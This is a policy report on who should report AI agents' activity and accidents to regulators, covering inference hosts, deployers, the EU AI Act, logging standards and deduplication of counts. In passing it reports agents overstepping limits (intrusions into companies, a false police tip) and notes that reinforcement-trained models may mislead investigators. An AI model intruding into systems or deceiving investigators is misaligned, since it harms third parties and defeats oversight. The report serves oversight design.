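Supervising even a few large firms also takes a capable regulator. The federal centre that tests AI models receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. It has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). A regulator with only a handful of companies to question may still struggle to get a full account from one of them. In Europe, where a duty to report serious incidents already exists, the EU's AI Office judged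 OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face attack insufficient and opened an investigation, Fischer and Presta report.

The known incidents are also weaker evidence for a duty on model developers alone than they first appear. Accidents with self-hosted agents are much less likely to reach the press, so frontier developers would feature prominently in known incidents even if most accidents happened elsewhere.

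Those developers were also slow to notice the problems, although they ran most of the agents themselves. Hoefer describes another case, in which an Anthropic model under test sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected it in late September and notified the police in early October, and they criticised the delay. Google's Gemini broke into three companies while an outside laboratory was testing it. Fischer and Presta report that Google told the public nearly two months later, after *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

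In the visa case, the model filed its first application in May, and Anthropic found out in late September, at least three and a half months later. That is roughly how long open models take to catch up. Even if the event had qualified as a critical safety incident, New York's 72-hour reporting period would not have begun until Anthropic knew about it.

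## Which party should report?

No single party could report everything a regulator might want to know about agents, and deployers, who know the most, are the hardest to supervise. The most workable arrangement would ask each party only for facts it already holds. Inference hosts and gateways would report how many tool calls they handle, and makers of hosted scaffolds would report the length of runs and the approvals people gave. Deployers would report incidents, and regular figures only for the riskiest uses. Developers would still report on the agents they run themselves, and anyone harmed by an agent could file a report.

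### Five candidates

The table applies the same five tests to each candidate.

| Candidate | What it sees | How many there are | Can it bear the cost? | Does it gain from silence? | Private data involved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Calls to models on its own servers, and all the records of its own test agents | Dozens | Yes at the frontier, often not in small open-weight projects | Yes, after an accident | Customers' prompts |
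| Scaffold maker | Whole runs if the scaffold is hosted, otherwise only telemetry | Unknown, since anyone can write one | Yes for large companies, no for volunteers | Yes, if its defaults allowed the harm | Customers' files and code |
| Inference host or gateway | Calls to all the models it serves, in fragments of runs | Dozens of commercial ones | Yes, for simple counts | Little for totals, more for incidents | None for counts, customers' prompts for anything further |
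| Deployer | Nearly everything its own agents do | Millions | Large companies only | Yes, often the most | Its own data, including records of its staff |
| Affected outsider | Effects on its own systems | Anyone with a website or an account | Only for occasional incidents | Least, though a report can expose weak security | Its own logs |

There are too many deployers for a regulator to take reports from all of them. Model providers and hosts are far fewer. Canale and Soulis's catalogue of AI services has 50 entries for model providers and 69 for hosts, resellers, gateways and relays, so a regulator could write to all of them in a day. But each user who sets an agent to work is a deployer, and Meta's agent system Muse, released in September 2026, quickly gained over four million users, according to *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026). If four million deployers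 each sent in one form a year and an official spent a minute on each, reading the forms would take about 67,000 hours, the full-time work of roughly 39 people.

A developer often takes little legal risk by staying silent about an intrusion by its agent, but it is certain of bad publicity if it speaks up. American computer fraud law requires proof that an attacker intentionally entered a computer without authorisation, and Fischer and Presta point out that this requirement is hard to apply to an AI system that acts by itself. Most of the known intrusions by agents also exposed no personal data, so data breach laws would seldom have required a notice. A deployer may have even more to hide, because an accident can result from permissions that it set too loosely. An outsider has less reason to stay silent because it can blame somebody else. Hugging Face, for example, disclosed the July intrusion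 it suffered before OpenAI did.

The deployer is the only candidate that could report on its agents without reading other companies' data. But an agent's log also records what its user does. In the invented run, the log would show that the programmer approved a plan and then clicked nothing for over an hour, and her manager might draw conclusions from that. Requiring employers to collect approval figures could become a way of monitoring staff.

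### The case for inference hosts

Inference hosts are the best source for the number of tool calls. When a model requests a tool, the host usually returns the request to the scaffold in a set format, so a program can recognise a tool call without interpreting its content. Some scaffolds have the model write its requests as ordinary text, and a simple counter would miss these. Vercel already publishes the share of requests on its gateway that end in a tool call, which suggests that a gateway can easily produce such a figure.

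Hosts also receive the open-weight traffic that never reaches the models' developers. In the earlier worked example, when hosted open models dominated, adding hosts to the reporting rule raised the share of calls covered from 25% to 95%.

A host can also learn more than an outsider about which model an agent uses. The host of a modified model has the model's file and could compare it with known base models, as Bin Adil and Aamir's modelDNA does, if the host's contract with the customer allows that. An accident involving a renamed copy could then count towards the original model's record.

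But hosts see individual calls, not whole runs. Their totals could help a regulator work out an accident rate, but could not show whether agents are working longer without supervision, which is one of the main reasons for wanting activity reports. Gateways and hosts would also count the same calls twice unless the rule specified which of them must report each request.

The other difficulty is that customers expect confidentiality. Chan and colleagues list promises that companies were making to business customers in 2024, such as keeping no logs of inputs and outputs, deleting any logs after a set time, and switching off safety filters. Requiring hosts to keep conversations would break some of these promises, and banks or hospitals might move their agents elsewhere.

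A host could still count conversations without storing them, though, by adding one to a total and discarding the text. Similarly, Chan and colleagues compare a filter that deletes harmful text messages as they arrive with an archive of everyone's chats. Google's "no-logging" option at the time still kept logs for 72 hours, so such promises may leave some room for processing.

Confidentiality is a serious obstacle if a regulator asks for more than counts. Anthropic needed Claude to read the context of each tool call to estimate how risky it was or whether a person was involved. A host could do the same as requests pass through, but its customers would have to accept a program judging their work for a report to the authorities. Its estimates would also contain the kinds of errors Anthropic found. A regulator could start with monthly totals of tool calls for each model, which hosts can supply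 without reading the content of requests.

### Proposals that go beyond developers

Some recent proposals still apply only to developers, sometimes for the good reason that only developers hold the relevant records. In October 2026, for example, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that AI companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*).

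Chan and colleagues look further down the supply chain. They want more "visibility", meaning information about where, why, how and by whom agents are used, and examine three ways to get it.

An agent identifier is a label attached to an agent's output. On a request to an online service, it could be a short header like the ones web browsers already send. With such a header, the email service in the invented run could have counted messages from agents without reading them. Such counts could show governments how much agents are used in high-risk settings. An identifier can also point to an "agent card", a record of details such as the agent's user, developers, tools and permissions. Chan and colleagues give the example of a regulator who receives complaints about a financial scam. The regulator looks up the identifier attached to the transactions, finds the card, and asks the company running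 the agent to investigate or shut it down.

The card should list every party involved. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (2024) recommends that governments support identifiers that show which developer is accountable for an agent. In the invented run, a single name would have been misleading, because the agent used models from two developers and neither developer ran them.

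Real-time monitoring examines an agent's activity as it happens, so a company can stop a harmful action. It can work without stored logs, but it finds only problems that a program can recognise immediately. Some problems also involve several agents that each look harmless alone. For instance, agents that set prices could collude, and a monitor might detect this only from the way their prices move together.

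Activity logs, the third measure, let investigators work out afterwards what went wrong. More detailed logs are more useful, but they also reveal more about the user. Some harms, such as bias in an agent that hires staff, may emerge so slowly that the log has to be kept after the agent is no longer in use.

Chan and colleagues focus on companies that run models or agents as a service, which are mostly inference hosts and makers of hosted scaffolds. In 2024 they expected these companies to handle a substantial share of agent activity, because the most capable models were available only through them and because using a service was easier than running a model oneself. The first reason has weakened, since open models are now only months behind the frontier. The second still supports a reporting duty for hosts, which run both open and closed models. Chan and colleagues did not call for any of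 the measures to be introduced immediately, because they wanted more research into feasibility and privacy first.

Matias and Zhang want incident reporting to span the whole deployment supply chain, because developers cannot observe incidents with open-weight models. Their memo for the Citizens and Technology Lab at Cornell University responds to New York's RAISE Act, which they regard as an important step that leaves out agents and open models.

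They would also replace thresholds based on computing power with criteria based on an agent's autonomy, the context in which it works and the tools it can use. A model's developer knows how much computing went into training, but the deployer knows whether the agent is working on a hospital's records or a holiday plan, and the maker of the scaffold knows which tools it offers and which actions need approval by default. A regulator who adopted these criteria would struggle to apply them using only developers' reports.

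Matias and Zhang illustrate the danger from open models with a June 2026 study in which University of Toronto researchers showed that publicly available local models could power a worm, a program that copies itself between devices. This worm adapts its strategy as it spreads. If its model ran entirely on infected machines, no inference host would receive a request, and the person who released the worm would not file a report, so the victims would have to.

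The memo also warns that models trained by reinforcement learning, in which a model is rewarded for reaching a goal, have an incentive to mislead testers and incident investigators. If so, an agent's own account of an accident is weak evidence, and records made by another party are more valuable. Matias and Zhang add that no standards exist for reporting AI incidents or analysing them afterwards. They believe the RAISE Act gives some actors a reason to avoid reporting. One such reason may be that the 72-hour deadline starts only once a developer knows enough about an incident. Matias and Zhang suggest strong standards on conflicts of interest and infrastructure that makes reports easier to file.

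### How Europe divides the duties

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in 2024, divides duties among the providers of general-purpose models, the providers of AI systems, and deployers. For example, one company might train a model, another might build it into an agent that screens job applicants, and an employer might use the agent. The Act classifies many uses of AI in employment as high-risk. National Law Review lists education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure as other areas with high-risk systems.

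| Party | Records | Incident reports |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of the model | Technical documentation, including information for companies that build on the model | Serious incidents, but only for the most powerful models |
| Provider of the high-risk system | Automatically generated logs under its control, for at least six months | Serious incidents, within 15 days at most |
| Deployer of the high-risk system | Automatically generated logs under its control, for at least six months | Serious incidents, immediately, to the provider first and then to the authorities |

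*Article 26*, in the European Commission's online copy of the Act, sets out the deployer's duties. As the deployer, the employer must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless data protection law provides otherwise. Six months may be too short for a hiring agent, but the requirement to suit the purpose could justify a longer period.

The words "under their control" also limit the employer's duty. If the recruitment software runs on its provider's servers and the employer receives only a ranked list of applicants, the employer may have no log to keep. The provider must then keep the log, under the rule reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. A log held only by an inference host might fall under neither duty, because the Act has no separate category for a company that runs a model for others, though such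 a company might count as a provider or a distributor depending on how it offers the model.

Each company keeps its logs instead of reporting them. Deployers must cooperate with authorities who ask questions, but nobody combines the logs, so a thousand employers could keep perfect records without anyone learning how many applicants their agents rejected last year. Article 26 requires regular figures for only one use, identifying people from biometric data after the event, as when police search recorded footage for a suspect. Deployers must report on this use every year, and one report can cover several deployments. This is the closest the article comes to requiring an activity report, and it shows that a legislature can demand one from deployers when the use is narrow and sensitive enough.

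If the employer identifies a serious incident, it informs the system's provider first, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. If it cannot reach the provider, it must report in the provider's place. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 73 Reporting of Serious Incidents* gives the provider's deadline as 15 days after the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes the result as clear accountability for providers and, "to a certain extent", for users.

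The duty to report covers only "serious incidents", which the Act defines narrowly. Fischer and Presta note that this definition arguably excludes the attack on Hugging Face, since nobody died and no critical infrastructure failed. The Commission's guidelines count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but the guidelines are not binding.

The European Commission's *Article 53* exempts developers of open-source models from preparing technical documentation and informing companies that build on the model, provided they release the weights and other details under a free and open licence. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. According to the European Commission's *Recital 104*, the exemption does not extend to models that present a systemic risk. The exemption reduces the information developers must provide about a model, but it does not reduce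 activity reporting, because they never had to count what agents did with the model. A company that builds a hiring agent on an exempt model still has its own duties and has to meet them with whatever the developer published.

Most of this system is not yet in operation. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law, postponed the duties for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Stand-alone systems, such as the hiring agent, must comply from 2 December 2027, and systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* does not list Article 73 among the postponed provisions. But Article 73 applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that define them are postponed, so it will probably have little effect before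 December 2027. The chapter on general-purpose models has applied since August 2025, so until the end of 2027 the Act's incident reporting will in practice fall almost entirely on developers of the most powerful models.

The delay may last longer for products already in use. The new law covers high-risk systems placed on the market before the start date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems meant for public authorities have a separate deadline of August 2030. An agent can get a new model every few months, so regulators will have to decide whether replacing the model is a significant change.

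The amending law also splits supervision. When one corporate group provides both a general-purpose model and a system built on it, the Commission's AI Office will oversee the system and the group's own use of it. National authorities will still oversee other deployers and some sectors with specialist supervisors. If a high-risk agent used a scaffold and a model from unrelated companies, each company could hold only some of its records, and reports about it could go to several authorities.

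Nearly all of these rules probably wouldn't apply to the hypothetical run. A coding agent that corrects Swiss franc totals is unlikely to be a high-risk system, so the invoicing company would have no duty under them to keep its log or report it.

### Burden, surveillance and displacement

The most common objection to spreading the duty is the burden it would impose. Small companies have no compliance staff, and volunteers who write open-source scaffolds may earn nothing from them. Because of this concern, European legislators extended simpler quality-management rules from very small providers of high-risk systems to all small and medium-sized ones. They also softened a duty to make staff competent in AI, partly because it burdened smaller companies.

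The AI Alliance, which campaigns for open-source AI, also objected to an early version of New York's RAISE Act that would have had developers monitor what happened downstream and report safety incidents within 72 hours. The group said, correctly, that this was infeasible for a developer that has released its weights. New York has since changed the bill, but the objection applies to any law that makes a developer answer for events it can't observe.

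A rule could avoid the problem by limiting each party's duty to activity that passes through its own systems. A volunteer whose scaffold sends no data back would then have nothing to report, and neither would Meta for a copy of Muse Glimmer on somebody's laptop. The AI Omnibus takes a similar approach in its ban on AI-generated intimate images. One recital suggests that providers who keep effective control of a system, for instance through a web interface, could follow up and report misuse, and it treats open-source release as a factor in deciding which corrections are reasonable. Under such a rule, however, self-hosted activity would remain invisible unless the deployer reported it.

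Trying to close that last gap raises the surveillance objection. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies renting out computing power could ask very large customers to prove that they have visibility measures in place. But they warn that a handful of these companies dominate the market, so monitoring their customers would amount to monitoring much of society, and a security failure at one of them could expose the data it had collected. Agents also do more and more of what people used to do themselves, so a record of someone's agents can reveal as much as a record of the person. Inspecting home computers would be even worse, and a determined offender could hide most of what it would reveal.

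Chan and colleagues propose limiting both the detail in the records and the number of records that anyone can see. A regulator might normally receive only totals, and have to show a compelling need before it could identify a user. They also mention differential privacy, which adds random noise to a statistic to hide whether any one person's records are in it. This works well for small customers. If a host processes 90 million calls a month, noise of a few thousand calls hardly affects the total, but it hides a customer who made 100 calls.

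Adding noise to a host's published call total works badly when one customer is very large. If a single company accounts for 40 million of the calls, a small amount of noise cannot hide its arrival or departure. Smaller hosts could easily be in this position because AI spending is concentrated in a few firms. The regulator could instead receive each host's total in confidence and publish only the sum for all hosts.

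Displacement is harder to answer because users can move their agents to whichever layer has no reporting duty, and may need to change only one setting to do so. In the starting case of the earlier worked example, a duty on closed-model developers alone covers 80% of calls. If 10% of all calls then move from closed models to hosted open models, coverage falls to 70%. If the duty also applies to hosts, coverage after the same move is 95%.

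Hosts can lose traffic too. If the rule exempts small hosts, and they handle a fifth of hosted open-weight calls (3% of all calls), coverage starts at 92%. It falls to 82% if 10% of all calls move from closed models to exempt hosts. Some customers could also rent a server and install the model themselves, so that hosts no longer see their calls. A small difference in the contract could then determine whether the company renting out the server counts as a host.

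It is unclear how many users would leave a gateway to avoid reporting. Gateway users often switch models, but price and quality are enough to explain that, and the effect of reporting duties on users may not have been studied. A monthly count that names no customers would give an ordinary company little reason to leave. If gateways had to name the customers involved in incidents, some of those customers would have a strong reason to leave, and they may be the most important ones to monitor.

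Rules can also push people towards large providers. If banks and online shops refused agents without an identifier from an approved company, people might have to switch from an agent they run themselves to a large provider's, even if that provider logged far more than necessary or did not support their language well. To limit this, Chan and colleagues suggest that an independent body could certify identifiers for everyone, following the example of Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that issues free security certificates to websites.

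### Size thresholds and incident-only duties

Two common compromises are to exempt small parties and to require reports only after something goes wrong. They meet different objections.

| Objection | Size threshold | Duty limited to incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Burden on small deployers and projects | Mostly meets it | Mostly meets it, since few would ever file a report |
| Surveillance of private computing | Meets it for individuals | Largely meets it, since inspection follows an accident |
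| Displacement to another layer | Makes it worse | Leaves it, and gives careless users a reason to move |
| Gain from silence | Does not affect it | Makes it worse |

Chan and colleagues consider requiring visibility measures only from businesses above a certain size, because business uses may matter more than personal ones. As a precedent, the US regulator of futures trading collects identifying information from traders whose transactions exceed a threshold. A threshold is attractive for AI because spending is concentrated. A rule could exempt 99% of the businesses in Ramp's data and still cover most of the spending in that data on OpenAI and Anthropic.

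The choice of unit matters, however. With a threshold of one million tool calls a year, the invoicing company would have to report if it had 50 programmers who each started five runs of a hundred calls on each of 220 working days, for a total of 5.5 million calls. A hobbyist who did one such run every day would make 36,500 calls and would not have to report. But the company can't know whether it exceeds the threshold until it has counted its calls, which is most of the work of reporting them. A threshold based on spending would be easier to apply, since the company already has the invoices, but it would miss heavy users of cheap open models and anyone who runs a model on their own hardware.

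A large company might also divide its agents among subsidiaries that each stay below the threshold. Size is a poor indicator of danger, since one person with one computer could start the Toronto researchers' worm.

If only incidents had to be reported, the hobbyist and the invoicing company would have nothing to report in a normal year. Investigators would also need far less private data, because they would examine only the run that had caused harm. The EU places roughly this duty on deployers of high-risk systems. Calculating a failure rate, though, would still require the hosts' totals.

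Such a duty also depends on people reporting their own mistakes. Matias and Zhang's proposal to make reporting easier would help those who are busy. For those who fear the consequences, Chan and colleagues suggest that courts or regulators could consider good practice when deciding the liability of someone who runs their own agent. Similarly, under American health privacy law, a company's security practices can already reduce its fines. Deployers would then have something to gain from keeping proper logs and reporting promptly. Reports from affected outsiders, which New York's mechanism will accept, would reveal some of the incidents that deployers still don't report.

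## How could several parties' reports be combined?

If hosts, scaffold makers and deployers all report on agents, their figures will include many of the same runs. Suppose agents carry out 1,000 runs in a month. Of these, 400 use only provider A's models, 200 use only provider B's, and 400 use both. Provider A correctly reports 800 runs and provider B correctly reports 600, but adding the two figures gives 1,400 because the 400 shared runs are counted twice.

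Reports from other parties can count the same runs again. Suppose the makers of hosted scaffolds report 600 of the same runs and large deployers report 300. The authority's four figures now add up to 2,300. If ten of the 1,000 runs caused an accident, the true accident rate is 1%, but dividing by the inflated total gives 0.43%, less than half the true rate. The example also assumes that a provider can recognise a run, which Anthropic could not do with the requests to its public interface.

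### Why subtracting an average fails

An authority that knew the overlap could correct the total. If a survey found that 40% of runs used both providers, the authority could divide 1,400 by 1.4 and get 1,000. Without the survey, the authority would know only that there were between 800 and 1,400 runs. The true number is 800 if every run on B's models also used A's, and 1,400 if none did.

A survey also goes out of date. Suppose that a few months later agents still carry out 1,000 runs, but 600 of those runs now use both providers because more programmers plan with one model and edit with another. The providers' reports add up to 1,600. Dividing by the old figure of 1.4 gives 1,143, an apparent rise of 14% even though the number of runs hasn't changed.

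Even a current average can mislead, because some kinds of agent mix models far more than others. If 500 of the runs come from customer-support agents that each use a single model, their overlap is zero, and dividing their total by 1.4 would give 357 and leave out 143 real runs.

### An identifier that travels with the run

The authority can measure the overlap if every party records the same identifier for a run. The scaffold would create a random identifier when the run starts and attach it to every request. In the invented run about Swiss francs, the reseller would record the identifier with its ten calls, the second host with its ninety, and the email service with the message. Each would send the authority its list of identifiers. In the example of 1,000 runs, the authority would receive 800 identifiers from A and 600 from B, find 400 on both lists, and count 1,000 different runs.

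A suitable label already exists for web traffic. The traceparent header, a World Wide Web Consortium standard, carries a trace ID that links requests across different vendors' software. A trace is the record of one connected chain of operations, such as a request and everything it sets off. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a proposed design for running agents across many systems, reuses this header.

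But a trace may not match what an authority wants to count. A new trace may begin when an agent retries a failed step, hands work to a subagent or returns to a task an hour later. The AOS design therefore records traces separately from delegations, the tasks and permissions that people give to agents. One delegation can produce several traces, each of which can also contain work for other delegations.

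### Tying each tool call to a delegation

In *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems*, Mishra and Sharad (2026) present a scheme that records the delegation behind each tool call. Both work at Splunk, a Cisco company that sells log-search software. They define a delegation as a lasting authorisation that a person or service gives to an agent, and they want an investigator to be able to find everything the agent did under it.

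They first show that ordinary logs don't always make clear which steps belong to the same task. In one example, an agent reads a document, searches the chat program Slack, reads a second document, posts to Slack and writes a report, all within a short time and for the same user. Each step has its own trace ID. An investigator would count one task when grouping the steps by time, two when grouping them by program and five when grouping them by trace. The log doesn't contain enough information to tell which count is right.

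Mishra and Sharad also prove the general point. If a log doesn't record which delegation each step belongs to, the steps could be assigned differently without changing the log, so the log can't show which assignment is correct. The paper's six-step example fails to illustrate this because the two groupings it compares are identical, but the proof doesn't depend on that example. The proof shows that logs can be ambiguous, but it doesn't show how often real logs are.

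A session ID, the obvious remedy, has three weaknesses. Agents that work together in different programs create separate sessions, retries can create several sessions for one delegation, and the ID is a flat label, so it cannot show that one agent started another.

The scheme uses a piece of software between the agent and its tools. Mishra and Sharad call it a gateway, but it has a different job from services such as OpenRouter, which pass requests to models, so "tool gateway" is a clearer name. It handles each tool call in four steps:

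1. It intercepts the call and notes the tool, the operation, the time and the result.
2. It attaches a delegation ID, which it ties to the authenticated person or service that gave the agent the task. If the agent passes work to a subagent, the subagent's delegation gets its own ID and a link to the parent.
3. It translates the tool's own name for the operation into a common verb. The four basic verbs are read, write, share and invoke, so downloading a file counts as "read" and adding a collaborator as "share".
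4. It saves the record without the prompt or the contents of the file or message. If a call arrives without a delegation, the tool gateway marks the delegation as unknown, so the gap is visible.

The tool gateway creates or checks the IDs itself and treats any label from the agent as a hint. Otherwise, a faulty or malicious agent could record its actions under someone else's task.

In the invented run, the scheme would record different calls depending on where the company puts it. Nearly all the agent's tool calls read files, edited them or ran tests on the programmer's own laptop, so a tool gateway that watches network traffic would record only the email, one call out of a hundred. A gateway built into the scaffold could record all hundred, but Mishra and Sharad expect its coverage to be less reliable because it depends on how each agent is built.

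The scheme also leaves out model hosts, since requests to a model do not pass through a gateway between the agent and its tools. For their reports to match the others, the scaffold would have to put the delegation ID on its requests to models too. A delegation can also last longer than a run. If the programmer authorised the agent on Monday to fix every complaint that arrived that week, the company might record one delegation and fifty runs, so a reporting rule has to specify whether it counts delegations or runs.

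### How Mishra and Sharad tested it

For the main test, the researchers generated artificial activity for 10,000 users and 100,000 agents, with 3,000 runs of each of three kinds of task. In the first, an agent reads from several tools in parallel and then writes a summary. The second involves several cooperating agents, and the third involves many retries. The researchers gave only 60% to 80% of the steps a trace ID, to imitate the patchy records of real companies. They compared their scheme with grouping by trace, by time, and by a mixture of the two.

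Mishra and Sharad's scheme grouped every step correctly, but this was guaranteed because the tool gateway both attached the IDs and supplied the correct answers used to check the grouping. They acknowledge that this holds "by construction" for the steps visible to the gateway. The test therefore shows only how badly the other methods do.

Grouping by trace did badly on two of the three kinds of task, recovering 6% of a typical delegation's steps in the parallel task and 4% in the task with retries. A typical delegation was scattered across 35 unconnected pieces in the first and 55 in the second, so an activity report that treated each piece as a run would have counted dozens of runs instead of one. These numbers depend on the settings the researchers chose and may not resemble any real company's. The task with several agents hardly tested whether the methods could follow work from one agent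 to another, because each delegation happened to produce a single connected trace.

The comparison among the older methods is less reliable. The paper's text and results table are inconsistent about which method produced some of the worst scores. The researchers also measured how many of a delegation's steps each method found, but not how many unrelated steps it included. A method that put every step into one group would score perfectly on that measure but be useless for counting runs.

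In a small second test with real tool calls, the scheme added 247 bytes to each record and delayed 95% of calls by less than 0.3 milliseconds. At that rate, the invoicing company from the earlier example, with 5.5 million calls a year, would need about 1.4 gigabytes of extra storage a year. Mishra and Sharad expect more overhead at full scale, but storage is unlikely to be the obstacle.

### Common formats for the records

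Parties can compare records only if they use the same names for the same things. In Drupal, an open-source system for building websites, for example, AI modules marked related requests with custom labels. According to the Drupal proposal *Standardize thread/caller correlation on AI OTel spans (map tags to gen_ai.conversation.id)*, every program that read these labels had to work out the grouping for itself. Developers later added a new label that none of those programs recognised. The proposal would replace the labels with a standard field.

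That field comes from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that defines how software records and exports what it does. Its conventions for generative AI describe each operation as a "span", a timed record with named fields. Separate spans can record an agent starting, a request to a model and a tool call. The table lists the fields most useful for an activity report, as OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defined them in April 2026.

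| Information | Field | When software must fill it in |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of operation | gen_ai.operation.name | Always |
| Provider of the model | gen_ai.provider.name | Always, to the software's best knowledge |
| Model requested | gen_ai.request.model | If available |
| Conversation or session | gen_ai.conversation.id | If available |
| Agent | gen_ai.agent.id | If applicable |
| Tokens used | gen_ai.usage.input_tokens and output_tokens | Recommended |
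| Messages | gen_ai.input.messages | Only if the user chooses to record them |

All of these fields had the status "Development", so OpenTelemetry could still change them. By the end of April it had added an operation for starting a whole workflow. OpenTelemetry's notice *Moved* now directs readers to a separate repository for the generative AI conventions. In *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, an article for a company that sells gateways, Wang (2026) dates the move to June and found no official release in the new repository on 21 August.

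The conversation ID matters most for counting runs, but software can leave it out. Under OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events*, software should fill in the ID when it is readily available, for example when a scaffold manages the conversation history. Developers who manage the history themselves can choose whether to add it. The provider field is compulsory but can be wrong, because many hosts accept requests in OpenAI's format and software may record "openai" when another company ran the model. An authority that used this field to sort activity by host could wrongly attribute other hosts' calls to OpenAI.

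A figure for approvals would need more than these fields. *the otel genai spec has an implicit reader*, an opinion piece by the company TinyFish, argues that the conventions help developers find bugs but do not yet provide the evidence of approvals and authorisations that an auditor needs.

Makers of widely used agents have nevertheless adopted the project's tools. According to OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call*, GitHub's Copilot in the editor VS Code exports traces, metrics and events, OpenAI's Codex exports metrics and logs, and Claude Code exports metrics, logs and, in a trial version, traces. By default the records leave out prompts and the details of tool calls. OpenTelemetry's *AI Agent Observability* lists CrewAI among the scaffolds with built-in export. Docker's *OpenTelemetry Tracing* describes the closest match to a run identifier, a trace that joins an agent's model calls, tool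 calls and subagents into one record. Datadog, which sells monitoring software, also supports the conventions, according to Groves, Potts and Roper.

Adoption has not yet produced any public count. Users of Docker's agent and of Copilot in VS Code have to turn the export on, and the records go wherever the user sends them. By default, Copilot sends them to the user's own computer. Older formats also remain in use. Kube Agentic Networking's *Observability in Agentic Networking*, a proposal for systems that route agents' traffic, follows OpenTelemetry but also allows for OpenInference, which predates these conventions, and OpenLLMetry, which extends OpenTelemetry.

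### Where identifiers fail

A shared identifier stops linking reports as soon as one party drops it. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code accepts an outside trace ID when another program starts it but ignores the ID in an interactive session. If a company's ticket system began a run and a programmer continued it by opening Claude Code, the programmer's part would appear under a different trace. GitHub's Copilot toolkit has a similar gap. It links an application's own trace to Copilot's only if the developer adds an optional piece of code, according to GitHub's *Built-in telemetry support*.

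Losing a run's original identifier causes less error if the field is left blank than if software fills in a new one. In the earlier example, suppose that 100 of the 400 runs that use both providers reach provider B without their original identifier. If software has given them new identifiers, the authority counts 1,100 runs and has no sign of an error. If the field is blank, B reports 500 identifiers and 100 unlabelled runs, so the authority knows that the total lies between 1,000 and 1,100. A reporting rule should therefore require software to leave the field empty when it does not know the identifier, as the tool gateway does with unknown delegations.

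Identifiers also do not cover self-hosted agents unless their operators take part. Mishra and Sharad point out that an investigator can notice missing records with a list of the tools that should have produced them. A company may have such a list for its own systems, but nobody has one for agents on home computers, so a lack of reports from those computers would not show whether they ran no agents or many.

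People inside the scheme can also defeat it. In an example from Mishra and Sharad, an employee issues ten delegations that each read one sensitive document and an eleventh that sends the contents out. No single record looks alarming, and a count of delegations shows eleven tasks instead of one. An investigator can link the records by searching for all of the employee's delegations, but only if the records name the employee.

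That requirement conflicts with privacy. Mishra and Sharad's records must include the user's ID as well as the delegation's. The Australian framework *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends persistent IDs for individual agents, linked to the people or organisations they act for. These IDs help an investigator after an accident, but they would also let companies that compare records follow one person's agents from service to service for as long as the ID lasts. Even if an ID lasted for only one run, the reseller and the email service in the invented run could use it to match their records. The reseller could then learn which customer had complained, and the email service could learn what was wrong with the software.

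There are ways to limit this. The AOS design keeps sensitive data out of the headers, which carry only short references to protected records. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends credentials that expire, cover a defined scope and cannot pass from one agent to another. It makes agent developers responsible for building the system that issues these credentials, and deployers responsible for managing them, including rechecking them when an agent's model changes. A random identifier for each run is enough for counting. The deployer alone could keep the record of who started the run, and an investigator could ask for it after an accident.

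### Sharing counts but not identifiers

Reporters can also avoid handing over the identifiers themselves. In the simplest method, they share a key that they keep from the authority, and each reporter uses it to turn identifiers into codes with a keyed hash, which always gives the same code for the same identifier and key. The authority counts the distinct codes but, without the key, cannot match them to the identifiers in any log it later obtains. Changing the key every month would stop it from following an identifier from one month to the next. The protection fails if any reporter gives the authority the key.

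Reporters could send the authority only the codes that end in 00, about one in a hundred. Every reporter gives the same run the same code, so they would all keep or drop the same runs, and the authority could still see which runs were reported more than once. For a million runs, it would receive about 10,000 different codes and multiply by 100 to estimate the total, typically with an error of about 1%.

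Private set intersection, an established cryptographic technique, removes the need for a shared key. Each provider scrambles its identifiers with its own secret key, then sends them to the other provider, which scrambles them again with its key. The order of scrambling doesn't affect the result, so a run on both lists ends up with the same doubly scrambled code. If provider B shuffles A's list before returning it, A can learn that 400 codes match but not which runs they belong to. The providers can then report 800 + 600 − 400 = 1,000 runs.

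This works well for two reporters, but the number of possible overlaps grows quickly as more are added. Ten reporters can form 1,013 different groups of two or more, and correcting the total exactly may require the overlap for each group. Sending hashed codes to one authority avoids this problem because the authority can remove the duplicates. Every version requires the scaffold to put the same identifier on all of a run's requests.

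### One unit for each reporting party

The division of duties suggested earlier would also avoid most double counting without identifiers, if hosts report only tool calls, makers of hosted scaffolds report only runs, and deployers report only outcomes such as accidents.

| Reporter | Unit | Reported | What could still cause double counting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference hosts | Tool calls | 50,000 | A gateway that reports the same calls |
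| Makers of hosted scaffolds | Runs | 600 | One scaffold's agent starting an agent in another scaffold |
| Large deployers | Accidents | 3 | Two companies reporting the same accident |

Hosts' counts of tool calls can be added together without double counting, because one model on one host requests each call. If host A's models requested 20,000 calls and host B's requested 30,000, the total is 50,000, even if some runs used both hosts. This works only if each host counts just the calls its own models request and ignores earlier calls in the conversation history.

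The columns should never be added, and dividing one by another can also mislead. Dividing the hosts' 50,000 calls by the 600 reported runs gives 83 calls per run, but the true average is 50 because the hosts counted calls from all 1,000 runs, including 400 whose scaffolds did not report. Likewise, if the three accidents occurred in the large deployers' 300 runs, the accident rate for those runs is 1%, but dividing by all 1,000 runs would give 0.3%.

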